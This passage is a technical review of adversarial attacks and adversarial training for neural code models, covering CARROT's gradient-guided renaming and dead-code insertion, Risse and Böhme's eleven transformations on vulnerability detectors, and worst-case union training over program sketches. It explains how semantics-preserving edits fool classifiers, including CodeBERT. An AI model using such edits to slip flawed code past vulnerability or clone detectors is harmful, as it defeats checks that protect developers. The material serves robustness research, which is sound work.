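where $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of the two names and $\nabla_{e_p} J$ is the gradient at position $p$. One backward pass through the network provides the gradient at every position, and the attacker can then score thousands of candidate names with cheap multiplications. The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and swapping one name for another can be a large one, so it's still necessary to run the model on the chosen name and check.

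Each occurrence of a name adds a term to the sum, so a name that occurs often makes a good target.

CARROT's developers suggest that this guidance lets the attack succeed with fewer edits. They also combined their attacks to estimate worst-case robustness on OJ. Their estimate was on average 19 times lower than MHM's and over 50 times lower than the one from random renaming. Part of that gap comes from editing statements as well as names, but MHM was still clearly a weaker test. Against some other models, including CodeBERT, it generally did worse than random renaming. The developers say this may be because they gave it only ten candidate names per step.

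### Inserting statements: S-CARROT

S-CARROT keeps the existing names and adds dead code, again using the gradient to guide the search. A C program can contain a lot of dead code without behaving differently. For example, an empty branch such as `if (0) { }` is legal almost anywhere a statement is.

A program with three variables has only three names to change, but it may have dozens of places to insert a statement, and the attacker can insert more than one. Insertion leaves the original code intact, though, so a model that could ignore the added statements would still have all the evidence it had before, whereas renaming destroys evidence the model was using.

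The tokens of an empty branch are ordinary keywords and brackets, so unlike the unused variable in the code2vec attack, it has no odd name that a model could learn to ignore.

### Adding new examples during training

Zhang and colleagues attacked a finished model once and trained a new one on the results. CARROT instead attacks the model at intervals during training, adds the resulting adversarial programs to the training data with their original labels, and continues training on the larger set.

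Attacking in repeated rounds is closer to the min-max objective than attacking once, because each round can target the names the model has newly come to rely on. It is still an approximation because the examples from one round become outdated before the next begins.

In most settings, each single-attack model received 2,000 adversarial examples and the model trained on both attacks received 4,000.

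### What carried over on program classification

The table shows the accuracy of the LSTM on OJ, in per cent, under each gradient-guided attack.

| Trained against | I-CARROT (renaming) | S-CARROT (statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9 | 20.1 |
| Renaming | 29.4 | 24.3 |
| Statements | 9.3 | 53.8 |
| Both | 30.1 | 52.7 |

Both kinds of training worked against the edits they targeted. Renaming training raised accuracy under renaming by 21.5 points, and statement training raised accuracy under statement edits by 33.7 points. Very little of either gain carried over to the other kind of edit. Renaming training raised accuracy under statement edits by 4.2 points, a transfer ratio (the gain as a share of the gain from training on the right attack) of 4.2/33.7, or about 0.12. Statement training raised accuracy under renaming by 1.4 points, a ratio of 1.4/21.5, or about 0.07.

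The smaller of these gains, 1.4 points, may be due to chance. CARROT's developers repeated their attacks five times on a random fifth of the test set and averaged the results. If their test set was about as large as the 9,718 programs that Zhang and colleagues used, a fifth is about 1,940 programs, and the standard error of a difference between two scores near 9% is about 0.9 points for a single sample. The smaller gain is not much larger than that. The gain of 4.2 points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, which repeating the attack doesn't measure.

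Some of the shortfall arises even within one attack family. MHM and I-CARROT both rename identifiers and differ only in how they search for names, yet MHM training gave only about half the protection against I-CARROT that I-CARROT's own training did (roughly 11 points compared with 21.5, a ratio of about 0.52). Part of this gap is probably due to MHM's weaker search, which gives the model easier examples to learn from.

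That makes 0.52 a fairer baseline than 1 for the ratios between families. About a quarter as much protection carried over from renaming to statement edits as carried over when the search method changed (0.12 against 0.52), and even less carried over from statement edits to renaming.

Training on renaming carried over to statement-level edits far less here than in the code2vec experiment. The models and tasks differ, but the most likely reason is that the dead code in the code2vec experiment was little more than an odd name, while the code inserted here was more varied.

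Both off-diagonal scores rose slightly, so there is no sign here of the conflict between cues that can make training on one attack harmful against another. An LSTM that relies less on names must rely more on something else, but inserted statements did not disrupt this model more than the original.

### ASTNN transfers more

On the same task, renaming training raised ASTNN's accuracy under S-CARROT from 75.4% to 82.5%, a gain of 7.1 points, compared with 4.2 points for the LSTM.

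The gain in points understates the difference between ASTNN and the LSTM. ASTNN was only 24.6 points short of 100% under this attack, so training directly on statement edits could have added at most that much. If such training helps at all, the transfer ratio is at least 7.1/24.6, or 0.29, which is more than twice the LSTM's ratio on the same programs and pair of attacks.

ASTNN's high starting score under S-CARROT fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that adding the syntax tree to a Transformer's input protects it from inserted code but barely from renaming. The renaming attack MHM succeeded against ASTNN on 92.1% of programs, which shows that the tree gave it no such protection against renaming.

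It is less clear why renaming training carries over better to a tree-based model. Inserted code may make ASTNN slightly less certain, causing errors only where it was relying on a misleading name. Training it to rely less on names would then remove some of those errors. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that the transfer ratio depends on the model as well as the pair of attacks, so 0.12 can't be assumed to hold for renaming and statement-level edits in general.

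### Negative transfer on clone detection

The results for clone detection are worse. Training the LSTM on statement edits lowered its clean F1 on OJClone from 90.7 to 84.1 and, in a case of negative transfer, its F1 under MHM from 5.0 to 2.6.

In the other direction, training on MHM also lowered the LSTM's performance under S-CARROT, to 87% of its level without adversarial training. CARROT's developers single out this case as evidence that training on one level of edit may not protect against the other.

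These cases may be weak evidence, because a model with an F1 of 5.0 has already failed. If it raised no false alarms, that score would correspond to finding about 26 of every 1,000 clone pairs, and a score of 2.6 to finding about 13, so neither detector would be usable. The fall of 2.4 points is also smaller than the 6.6 points the model lost on clean programs, which suggests that statement training simply went badly on this task.

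The drop in clean F1 doesn't fully explain the drop under MHM, though. Clean F1 fell by about 7%, while F1 under MHM fell by nearly half. A proportional drop would have left it at about 4.6. Training on inserted statements may have made the LSTM depend more on names because its other cues became unreliable. Alternatively, scores this close to zero may vary a lot between training runs. Several runs with different random seeds could distinguish the two explanations.

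The drop under S-CARROT is given as a proportion, so the same caution applies. A fall to 87% of the original score would be a loss of 6.5 points from a starting F1 of 50, but only 0.65 points from a starting F1 of 5.

OJClone's scores are hard to interpret because most of its pairs are non-clones. A detector that calls every pair a non-clone is right about 93% of the time but has an F1 of zero. This imbalance may explain why CARROT's robustness estimates are above 40% for clone detection but below 10% for most models on OJ, even though the LSTM's F1 on OJClone is close to zero under renaming. If the estimates include non-clone pairs that are still classified as non-clones after the edit, most of the pairs they count are easy ones.

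### Does joint training do better?

On program classification, the LSTM trained on both attacks scored 30.1% under renaming and 52.7% under statement edits. The LSTMs trained on only one attack scored 29.4% and 53.8% against their own attacks. The jointly trained model was about as good as each of them at its own attack and far better than either at the other's. CARROT's developers report that joint training improved resistance to all the attacks they tried. The average improvement on OJ was a factor of 2.0 for the LSTM and 3.4 for ASTNN, and on OJClone it was 1.8 for the LSTM and 1.6 for ASTNN.

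But the joint model was usually trained on twice as many adversarial examples, and Zhang and colleagues had found that more examples tend to make a model more robust. The extra examples could therefore explain the result.

The joint model did well on both attacks because it trained on both. Its extra training examples can't explain the result. The first 2,000 renaming examples raised the LSTM's accuracy under statement edits by 4.2 points. If another 2,000 added as much, the renaming specialist would reach 28.5%, still 24 points behind the joint model. On the same assumption, doubling the statement examples would leave the statement specialist near 11% under renaming, compared with 30.1% for the joint model.

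The extra examples do matter for the comparison on each specialist's own attack. With 4,000 examples, the joint model could have had about as many of each kind as the specialists did. If it did, its scores show that learning a second attack did not interfere much with learning the first. They don't show whether a defender limited to 2,000 examples should split them between the two attacks. Training a joint model on 1,000 examples of each kind, or specialists on 4,000 each, would have answered that.

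Even with the larger budget, joint training sometimes does worse than training against renaming alone. On clone detection, the jointly trained LSTM had an F1 of 2.6 under I-CARROT, compared with 5.8 for the renaming specialist, and it also trailed that specialist in several other cells. These scores are again too low to be useful in practice, but they count against any claim that adding a second attack to training never reduces robustness to the first.

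The average improvement factors can also mislead, because the same gain in points produces a larger factor when the starting score is low. The LSTM gained 22 points under I-CARROT (from 7.9% to 30.1%) and 33 points under S-CARROT (from 20.1% to 52.7%), yet the factor is 3.8 for I-CARROT and only 2.6 for S-CARROT. ASTNN on OJ started at 75.4% under S-CARROT, so its score there could rise by a factor of at most 1.33 before reaching 100%. Its average factor of 3.4 must therefore come mainly from attacks under which the untrained model scored very low.

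Absolute scores remained low even after joint training. CARROT's worst-case estimate, which draws on both I-CARROT and S-CARROT, rose from 1.4% to 19.4% for the LSTM on OJ. The developers point out that this is nearly a fourteenfold improvement, but an attacker with both tools would still defeat the model on about four programs in five.

Those figures are close to what we would expect if the two attacks succeeded independently of each other. Multiplying the untrained model's two scores (7.9% and 20.1%) gives 1.6%, and multiplying the joint model's scores (30.1% and 52.7%) gives 15.9%. If the attacks are independent, knowing that a program resists one would be little help in predicting whether it resists the other, which fits the low transfer ratios. The match is only suggestive, because CARROT's estimate may not come from the same runs as the scores in the matrix.

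### Removing names before training

The CARROT paper concludes that a model trained only on token-level edits may not resist statement-level ones, and vice versa, so training should include diverse edits. "May" is appropriate because the paper's results range from a loss on clone detection to a transfer ratio of at least 0.29 for ASTNN.

As an alternative to training for known attacks, the developers also suggest a preprocessing step that renames the first identifier in every program to `var1`, the second to `var2` and so on. This would undo any renaming attack before the model sees the program. It would protect the LSTM on OJ from attacks that held its accuracy to only about 30% even after adversarial training. The developers warn that the step could also remove useful information and considerably lower accuracy on ordinary programs. The `sushu` example suggests it would do so here.

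Numbering identifiers by position is a defence against renaming, but it could increase the damage from dead code. If an attacker inserts an unused variable at the top of a program, that variable becomes `var1` and every later identifier moves up by one, so a single insertion renames the whole program. To prevent this, a defender would have to strip unused variables first or number identifiers in a way that doesn't depend on their position.

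### How far the results reach today

Zhang and colleagues' LSTM had fewer than 20 million weights, judging by the layer sizes they report. They also attacked larger and newer models, including CodeBERT, whose worst-case robustness they estimated at below 6% on a defect-prediction task. But their matrix of trained models covers only the LSTM and ASTNN, so it doesn't show how training transfers in a pre-trained Transformer.

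The attacks may rank differently on such models. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* used CARROT's random renaming, partly because it needs no access to the weights and partly because it had performed best against Transformers. If random names do as much damage to these models as carefully chosen ones, the gap between MHM and I-CARROT could shrink. So could the protection lost when an attack still renames identifiers but searches for the names differently.

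The difference in damage between renaming and statement-level edits has partly persisted. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) tested six models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and found five of them more robust to statement-level changes than to word-level ones, which include renaming. Llama 3 8B had a median robustness score of 0.652 under statement-level changes and 0.616 under word-level changes, a much narrower gap than the LSTM's 20.1% against 7.9%. The paper's statement-level changes include adding blank lines, a formatting change far milder than S-CARROT's edits. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found that inserting redundant code could still do serious damage to clone detectors.

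None of these results gives a transfer ratio for a current model, because a score under attack before training shows only how much performance training could recover. Later experiments have fine-tuned pre-trained models on one attack and tested them on others, but they don't always repeat CARROT's step of attacking each trained model again. For instance, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) uses fixed sets of adversarial examples to measure robustness across attacks.

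## Eleven transformations on vulnerability detectors: the Risse and Böhme experiments

The CARROT experiments compared one renaming attack with one dead-code attack, and trained only two small networks against them. In a 2023 preprint, *Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme treated CARROT's finding as preliminary and asked whether it would hold for other transformations, models and datasets. They tried 11 transformations on three pre-trained models. The final version, *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, appeared at USENIX Security in August 2024. It covers six models but leaves out an adversarial-training test from the preprint.

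The main experiment uses data augmentation rather than adversarial training. It therefore tests whether a model trained to handle one harmless edit can also handle another, which is easier than resisting an attacker.

### Training on one edit and testing on another

For each transformation $t_k$, the procedure, which Risse and Böhme call Algorithm 1, has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original functions and score it on the original test set.
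2. Apply $t_k$ to every test function and score the same model again.
3. Apply $t_k$ to every training function, train a new model on the result, and score it on the test set from step 2.
4. Score the new model on test sets changed by each of the other transformations, $t_j$.

Let $f_0$ be the model trained on original code, $f_k$ the model trained on code changed by $t_k$, $T_0$ the original test set and $T_k$ the test set changed by $t_k$. If $s(f, T)$ is the score of model $f$ on test set $T$ and there are $N$ transformations, the algorithm returns three averages:

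$$o_1 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \big[ s(f_0, T_k) - s(f_0, T_0) \big]$$

$$o_2 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \big[ s(f_k, T_k) - s(f_0, T_0) \big]$$

$$o_3 = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{k} \sum_{j \neq k} \big[ s(f_k, T_j) - s(f_0, T_0) \big]$$

The first measure, $o_1$, is the damage transformations do to a model with ordinary training. The second, $o_2$, is the damage that remains when a model is trained and tested on the same transformation, and $o_3$ is the damage when it is trained on one and tested on another. With 11 transformations, $o_3$ averages over 110 such pairs. The transformations don't depend on the model, so the attack doesn't have to be rerun for each trained model.

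The six models are UniXcoder, CoTexT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBart. All are Transformers from 2020 to 2022 that take code as tokens. The largest, CoTexT, has 222 million parameters. Five of them were among the best open-source entries on the vulnerability leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models.

The CodeXGLUE dataset, taken from an earlier collection called Devign, holds 26,400 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and Qemu, 45.6% of them labeled vulnerable. The VulDeePecker dataset holds C and C++ code from two public databases, and the flaws in that code are mainly errors in handling buffers and other resources. The test sets have about 2,700 and 16,000 functions, respectively. Risse and Böhme report accuracy on CodeXGLUE and F1 on VulDeePecker, where vulnerable functions are a minority.

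### The eleven edits

The table groups the transformations by this report's four families. The last column gives the loss of accuracy on CodeXGLUE, in percentage points, when only the test functions are transformed. Ranges run from the least to the most affected model.

| Family | Edit | Loss after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier renaming | Rename all parameters to a random token | About 1 or less |
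| Identifier renaming | Rename the function | About 1 or less |
| Dead-code insertion | Insert code that never runs | No figure given |
| Dead-code insertion | Define an extra void function and call it | 1.8 to 18.1 |
| Structural rewrite | Reorder the function's parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Structural rewrite | Move the function's code into a separate function | High only for CodeBERT |
| Formatting change | Insert white space | Below 1 on average |
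| Formatting change | Insert a comment | Highest for UniXcoder |
| Formatting change | Remove all comments | About 1 or less |
| Formatting change | Insert code from the training set as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Mixed | Apply one of the ten edits above, at random, to each function | No figure given |

Risse and Böhme group the edits differently. They count added comments and white space as inserted statements, and removed comments as removed statements, so their finding that insertion does more damage than renaming is partly about comments.

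Renaming did very little harm here, although it was among the most damaging edits in the studies by Li and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. This may be because the renaming was much milder: it changed only the names of parameters or the function itself, not local variables, and the new names weren't chosen to mislead the model. Vulnerability detection may also depend less on names than program classification does, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

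Changes to comments did far more damage than changes to white space. Comments containing code from the training set did about as much damage as reordering parameters. These detectors can receive a comment's text along with the code, and a model that processes a function as a string of tokens may not distinguish commented-out code from code that runs.

VulBERTa's results with this edit show how narrow the learned robustness can be. Only training on the same edit brought its accuracy back to the earlier level, even though one of the other edits also inserts a comment. The recovery also suggests that accuracy had not dropped simply because the extra text pushed most of the function past the model's input limit, since training couldn't have fixed that.

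A defender could avoid this problem by deleting comments from every program before the model receives it. That would make all three comment edits harmless without adversarial training. It would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since removing comments from only the test functions lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

### Average losses

The next table gives the points lost relative to the clean score of the model with ordinary training. Clean accuracy on CodeXGLUE ranged from 63.3% to 69.3%, and clean F1 on VulDeePecker from 86.5 to 88.0. "None" means only the test functions changed.

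| Model | CodeXGLUE: none | Same edit | Different edit | VulDeePecker: none | Same edit | Different edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| CoTexT | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| CodeBERT | 3.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 8.2 |
| VulBERTa | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| PLBart | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
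| Published average | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Training the models on the same edit used in testing recovered most of the lost performance, but training them on a different edit left them, on average, slightly worse off than ordinary training did. This happened with all six models on CodeXGLUE.

The averages also give a rough transfer ratio. On CodeXGLUE, training on the edit used in testing gained 1.8 points and training on a different edit lost 0.7, so the ratio is −0.7/1.8, or about −0.4. The ratio on VulDeePecker is also about −0.4. On CARROT's program-classification task, the LSTM's ratios were slightly positive, at 0.12 and 0.07. All of these ratios are far below 1, which matters more than whether they are slightly above or below zero.

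The losses on CodeXGLUE look small partly because the detectors were not very good even on clean code. If the test set has the same mix of vulnerable and non-vulnerable code as the whole dataset, always answering "not vulnerable" would score 54.4%. The six models averaged 65.7% on clean code, 11.3 points better. A loss of 3.2 points is more than a quarter of that advantage.

The negative result on CodeXGLUE also depends on the metric, since transfer measured by F1 was close to zero instead of clearly negative. In the same experiments, the average F1 loss, calculated from the six models, was 2.1 points without matching training and 2.2 points after training on a different edit. Three of the six models did slightly better after training on the different edit.

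The way the scores were chosen adds more doubt. Risse and Böhme trained each model for ten epochs, and their charts use the highest test accuracy from any epoch. The table of averages seems to use the best value from any epoch for each metric separately. For UniXcoder on CodeXGLUE, it lists a recall (the share of vulnerable functions the model finds) of 78.7% and a false-alarm rate of 14.2%. A single model with those two values would have about 83% accuracy on this dataset, but the table gives 69.3%. A defender who doesn't know which edit is coming couldn't pick the best epoch for it, so losses in practice could be larger.

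### The two headline percentages

Risse and Böhme report that training on a different edit caused an additional decrease of 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. These are percentages of the earlier loss, not of accuracy. Each figure averages one ratio per model, so a model that had lost almost nothing counts as much as one that had lost a lot.

On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's loss rose from 0.6 to 2.0 points, an increase of 1.4 points that counts as 233% in the average. GraphCodeBERT lost about nine points in both cases and counts as −2%. Dividing the published average losses instead gives an additional decrease of about 28% on CodeXGLUE and 37% on VulDeePecker.

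The published VulDeePecker figures also don't match the six rows in the final table. Without matching training, those rows average a loss of 4.5 points, not 4.3, which lowers the 37% to about 32%. The mean of the six ratios is 91%, not 77.5%, and matching training restored 62% of the loss, not 66.2%. Replacing the CoTexT and VulBERTa rows with those from the 2023 preprint gives the published 77.5% and 66.2%. Risse and Böhme seem to have updated those two rows but not the percentages calculated from them.

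The change between versions also suggests how much these results vary. Without matching training, VulBERTa lost 6.7 points of F1 on VulDeePecker in the preprint and 8.2 in the final version. If retraining the model caused that difference, one model's result can move by 1.5 points, about as much as training on a different edit added to the average loss on that dataset.

On VulDeePecker, GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa were exceptions, doing better by 0.2 and 0.9 points of F1 after training on a different edit. But their accuracy fell by an extra 0.1 points each, so this is not good evidence of positive transfer. The average also doesn't show how much the models differed. The two that lost the most to begin with were barely affected by training on a different edit, while the other four all got worse.

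### A missing clean score

The algorithm applies $t_k$ to every training function, so the changed functions replace the original ones. If $t_k$ adds a function call, for example, every function in the training data contains that extra call. A test function with some other edit then differs from the training data in two ways, because it contains the new edit and lacks the extra call.

Algorithm 1 measures every loss from the clean score of $f_0$, and so combines these two effects. The loss for any pair of edits can be split as follows:

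$$s(f_k, T_j) - s(f_0, T_0) = \big[ s(f_k, T_j) - s(f_k, T_0) \big] + \big[ s(f_k, T_0) - s(f_0, T_0) \big]$$

The first bracket is the drop in the trained model's performance caused by editing the test functions. The second is the general drop in performance from training on altered code, which would appear even on unedited test functions.

Suppose a detector with ordinary training scores 65% on clean code and 62% under some edit. Another detector, trained on a different edit, scores 64% and 61% on the same two tests. Both lose three points under the edit, so the second detector's training neither helped nor hurt against it. Algorithm 1 would report losses of three and four points, an additional decrease of 33%.

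This is still negative transfer, but the remedy would be different. If the damage comes from training without ordinary code, the defender can train on the original functions as well as the edited ones, as Yefet and colleagues did with code2vec.

The CodeXGLUE results look more like a general drop in performance than greater sensitivity to new edits. Without matching training, models lost 1.5 to 4.3 points, and training on a different edit added 0.5 to 0.8 points to every model's loss. If models had become more sensitive to new edits, the extra loss would probably be larger for those that were more fragile to begin with.

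Renaming parameters, renaming the function, inserting white space and removing comments each lower the score by about a point or less, and one of these four is the test edit in 40 of the 110 pairs. A model has almost nothing to recover in those pairs, so it would show little gain even if it had learned something useful, while any loss of clean accuracy would count in full.

An appendix to the final version uses the missing clean scores. For each test edit, Risse and Böhme took the models trained on the other edits and compared their accuracy under that edit with their own clean accuracy, which isolates the first bracket. They describe the results as very similar to those for models with ordinary training. If so, training on the wrong edit gave no protection on average but didn't make the models more fragile either, and the extra 0.7 points would come mostly from lower clean accuracy after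 training on altered code. But "very similar" describes a chart, where a difference of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Publishing each trained model's clean score would settle the question.

### Pairs that are not so different

The third average counts a pair as different whenever the two edits aren't identical. For example, it treats inserting a plain comment and inserting a comment that contains code as different, although both belong to the formatting family. In 18 of the 110 pairs, both edits belong to the same family in the table above.

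Another 20 pairs involve the mixed transformation, which applies one of the ten edits at random to each function. When a model is trained on that mixture, about a tenth of its training functions contain the test edit. Only the remaining 72 pairs test transfer from one family to another.

These overlaps should make transfer between families look stronger than it is, so they strengthen the finding that there was little or none. But the paper doesn't include a complete cross-attack matrix, and an average over all 110 pairs can hide exceptions. For example, training on one renaming might help against the other, while training on comments might make a detector worse at handling reordered parameters. We also can't tell whether transfer between two transformations is equally strong in both directions.

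### Training on a mixture of the other edits

A defender would be more likely to train on several edits than on one. Risse and Böhme tested this kind of training by leaving out one edit at a time. They changed each training function with an edit chosen at random from the other nine, then tested the model on the edit they had left out. This is a form of average-loss union training that needs little compute, because it picks an edit at random instead of searching for the most harmful one.

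Training on the mixture worked better than any of the average results for training on a single wrong edit would suggest. For all six models on CodeXGLUE, it recovered some of the accuracy lost to the held-out edit, though less than training on that edit itself. The paper charts these results without giving averages, so the exact transfer ratio can't be calculated, but it would lie between 0 and 1.

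More training data can't explain the improvement because, unlike in most of CARROT's joint training, each training set had the same number of functions.

But the mixture always contained an edit similar to the held-out one, which is why Risse and Böhme expected an improvement. When they left out renamed parameters, the model still trained on renamed functions, and when they left out one comment edit, it still trained on the other two. They never held out a whole group of similar edits, so we can't tell from their test whether training on names, dead code and formatting would protect a detector from a structural rewrite.

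Training on the mixture may also have done less general harm to performance. About one in nine of its functions had only extra white space, and another one in nine had only lost its comments, if it had any. A model trained on the mixture therefore saw a lot of nearly ordinary code, unlike a model whose training functions all contained the same inserted call. Some of the improvement could come from avoiding that harm rather than from transfer. Leaving out all four formatting edits at once, and reporting clean scores, would help to separate these explanations.

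### An adversarial-training test

One experiment in the preprint comes closer to adversarial training. Risse and Böhme reimplemented the method of Yefet and colleagues, inserting a variable declaration and searching for a variable name that would raise the model's loss. They trained VulBERTa, CoTexT and PLBart this way, then tested them on functions changed by the 11 ordinary transformations.

Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points for VulBERTa, fell by 1.4 points for CoTexT and didn't change for PLBart. So training on a harder edit didn't protect the models against a wider range of edits. Protection transferred much better in the code2vec experiment, but the two attacks there had much more in common.

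The result is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. It covers one attack from 2019, and the preprint does not report how the trained models scored against that attack. If the training failed to protect against it, we would not expect the training to help against other attacks. Also, the 11 edits lowered the undefended models' scores on CodeXGLUE by only about two points, so there was very little room for improvement.

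### What the detectors had learned

Training a detector on the same transformation used to test it can restore its accuracy without making it better at recognizing what makes a function vulnerable. To check for this, Risse and Böhme built a test set that pairs vulnerable functions with the versions developers had fixed. The two versions often look much alike, and a detector that labels both the same way in every pair scores 50%.

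In the preprint, the three models averaged 51.8% after ordinary training and 51.7% after training on transformed code. So the models had learned to tolerate particular edits but were no better at detecting the flaw. This fits the poor transfer between edits, because a model that relies on incidental features has to learn separately about each edit that changes them. If it recognised the flaw itself, it would have a cue that none of the 11 edits should change.

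Wrong labels may limit what any training can achieve. For the final version of their paper, Risse and Böhme checked 100 CodeXGLUE functions labelled vulnerable. They found a flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes. They argue that wrong labels would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between training methods. That seems reasonable for large differences but is less reassuring for one of 0.7 points.

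Judging a function on its own also poses a more basic problem. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) report that nine in ten papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from the previous five years define the task this way. As security researchers, they would often first want to know how the rest of the program calls the function. For instance, a function that copies text into a buffer may be safe if every caller checks the length first, but dangerous if one doesn't.

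When a label depends on code the model isn't given, understanding the function perfectly is not enough to predict the label. A detector can then score well only by using features that happen to correlate with the label in that dataset, and an edit can disturb those features without changing what the function does. The argument that a classifier could in principle resist every semantics-preserving transformation therefore doesn't apply to these labels.

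### Later tests

Hort et al. (2025), in *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators*, tested two of the same models, VulBERTa and PLBart, also on the Devign data. They collected 94 transformations from 28 publications, implemented 39 of them, and found by hand that 23 of the 39 changed what the code means. They used the other 16 in three kinds of ensemble, which combine several predictions into one, but none improved either model's accuracy.

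The failed transformations show a risk in every experiment of this type. An edit that changes what a function does may also add or remove a flaw, making the old label wrong. A model that classifies the edited function correctly would then be marked as making an error. Risse and Böhme require only that an edit leave the vulnerability label unchanged, which is looser than requiring it to preserve behaviour. Reordering a function's parameters, for example, breaks any caller that still passes its arguments in the old order.

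Risse and Böhme also discuss a defence that uses causal learning to stop detectors from relying on superficial features such as variable names. It seems to work against simple renaming, but its developers didn't test it on transformations it wasn't designed for.

Neither of the 2025 studies trains a detector on one transformation and tests it on another, and there is no well-known replication of Algorithm 1 on a larger detector. Xu and colleagues' 2026 tests on clone detectors included much larger models but no adversarial training. The evidence on transfer in vulnerability detectors therefore still comes from models with at most 222 million parameters.

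## Training against the worst of eight transformations

Risse and Böhme picked the edits in their training mixture at random. A stricter kind of union training looks for the edit that most harms the current model's performance. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) trained models this way against a set of eight transformations, then attacked them with up to five transformations in a row.

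The task was to predict method names in Java and Python. F1 is calculated here over the words in the predicted name, so "find index" gets partial credit if the right answer is "index of target". The two models, seq2seq and code2seq, both produce the name word by word. Seq2seq processes the function as a sequence of tokens, while code2seq, a successor to code2vec, processes a sample of paths through the syntax tree. Both designs date from 2018 or earlier.

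### Program sketches

Most of the transformations involve a free choice. Renaming a variable requires a new name, and adding a print statement requires some text to print. Ramakrishnan and colleagues separate the two decisions. A transformation first produces a *program sketch*, which is a program with a hole in it, and a second step fills the hole. Renaming `sum` in the array example from earlier gives this sketch:

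```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int HOLE = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        HOLE += prices[i];
    }
    return HOLE;
}
```

The attacker must put the same token in every copy of a hole, and chooses it with one gradient step of the kind Yefet and colleagues used for variable names. Different holes in a sketch must get different tokens.

A *k-adversary* is an attacker who may apply a sequence of $k$ transformations and then fill the holes. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of eight transformations, $q$ a sequence of $k$ of them, $q(x)$ the sketch it makes from program $x$, and $h$ a choice of tokens for the holes, robust training aims for

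$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{A}^k} \; \max_{h} \; J(\theta, q(x)[h], y)$$

where $q(x)[h]$ is the completed program. With $k = 1$, this is the worst-case union objective that Tramèr and Boneh used for images, with eight attacks.

### The eight transformations

Henkel (2022), in *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts*, illustrates all eight on one function that computes a greatest common divisor.

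| Transformation | Family | Edit | What fills the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| RenameLocalVariables | Identifier renaming | Renames one local variable | New name |
| RenameParameters | Identifier renaming | Renames one parameter | New name |
| RenameFields | Identifier renaming | Renames one field | New name |
| AddDeadCode | Dead-code insertion | Adds `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }` at the start or end | Variable name |
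| InsertPrintStatements | Dead-code insertion | Adds one print statement at the start or end | Printed text |
| ReplaceTrueFalse | Structural rewrite | Replaces `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison | Token to compare with itself |
| WrapTryCatch | Structural rewrite | Puts the whole body inside a `try` block | Name of the caught exception |
| UnrollWhiles | Structural rewrite | Copies the body of a `while` loop once | No hole |

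The set covers three of the four attack families but omits formatting changes. The edits are also small. Each renaming changes one randomly chosen name, and the dead code always has the same form.

Two of the eight transformations may not strictly preserve behaviour. Adding a print statement changes what the program outputs, though not what the function returns. In Henkel's example of loop unrolling, the inner copy of the loop redeclares a variable `c` that is already in scope, which Java doesn't allow. If the tool does this in practice, the model would be training on some programs that don't compile, although the right name for the function would stay the same.

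When Henkel and colleagues applied the transformations one at a time, code2seq was generally more robust than seq2seq before any robust training, but it was up to 1.5 times more vulnerable to some of the attacks. In one of their examples, code2seq correctly named a function `indexOfTarget`, then changed its answer to `search` after someone added two logging statements, "Begin search" and "Found", which count as dead code. The model may have copied "search" from the inserted text.

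### Why the sketches come first and training uses one step

The transformations work on syntax trees, using program-analysis tools written for Java and Python, but the models take token sequences or tree paths as input. Running the tools on every program at every training step, and converting the result each time, would be very slow. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore generate all the sketches before training starts. During training, they only have to fill the holes, and doing this with the model's gradient takes little computation.

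This limits how long the sequences can be. A dataset of 100,000 programs needs at most 800,000 sketches for $k = 1$, but there are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ possible sequences of five transformations, so $k = 5$ would need about 3.3 billion. Training therefore uses only single transformations.

For the array function above, training goes as follows:

1. Before training, the tools try all eight transformations. The function has no `while` loop, no `true` or `false` and no field of its own, so only five of them change it.
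2. During training, the function joins a batch of other programs. For each transformation, the model's current gradient chooses a token for each hole, for example `index` in place of `sum`.
3. The model runs on the completed programs, which gives an average loss over the batch for each transformation.
4. The transformation with the highest average wins, and the weights change to reduce the loss on that version of the batch.
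5. The next batch goes through the same steps with the new weights, so a different transformation or token may win.

Choosing one transformation for the whole batch saves work, but it is weaker than the objective above, which chooses separately for each program. Suppose a batch contains two programs. Renaming gives them losses of 3.0 and 1.0, and dead code gives them 1.0 and 2.5. Renaming has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.75, so the model trains on renaming for both programs. Choosing separately would have selected renaming for the first program and dead code for the second, giving an average loss of 2.75.

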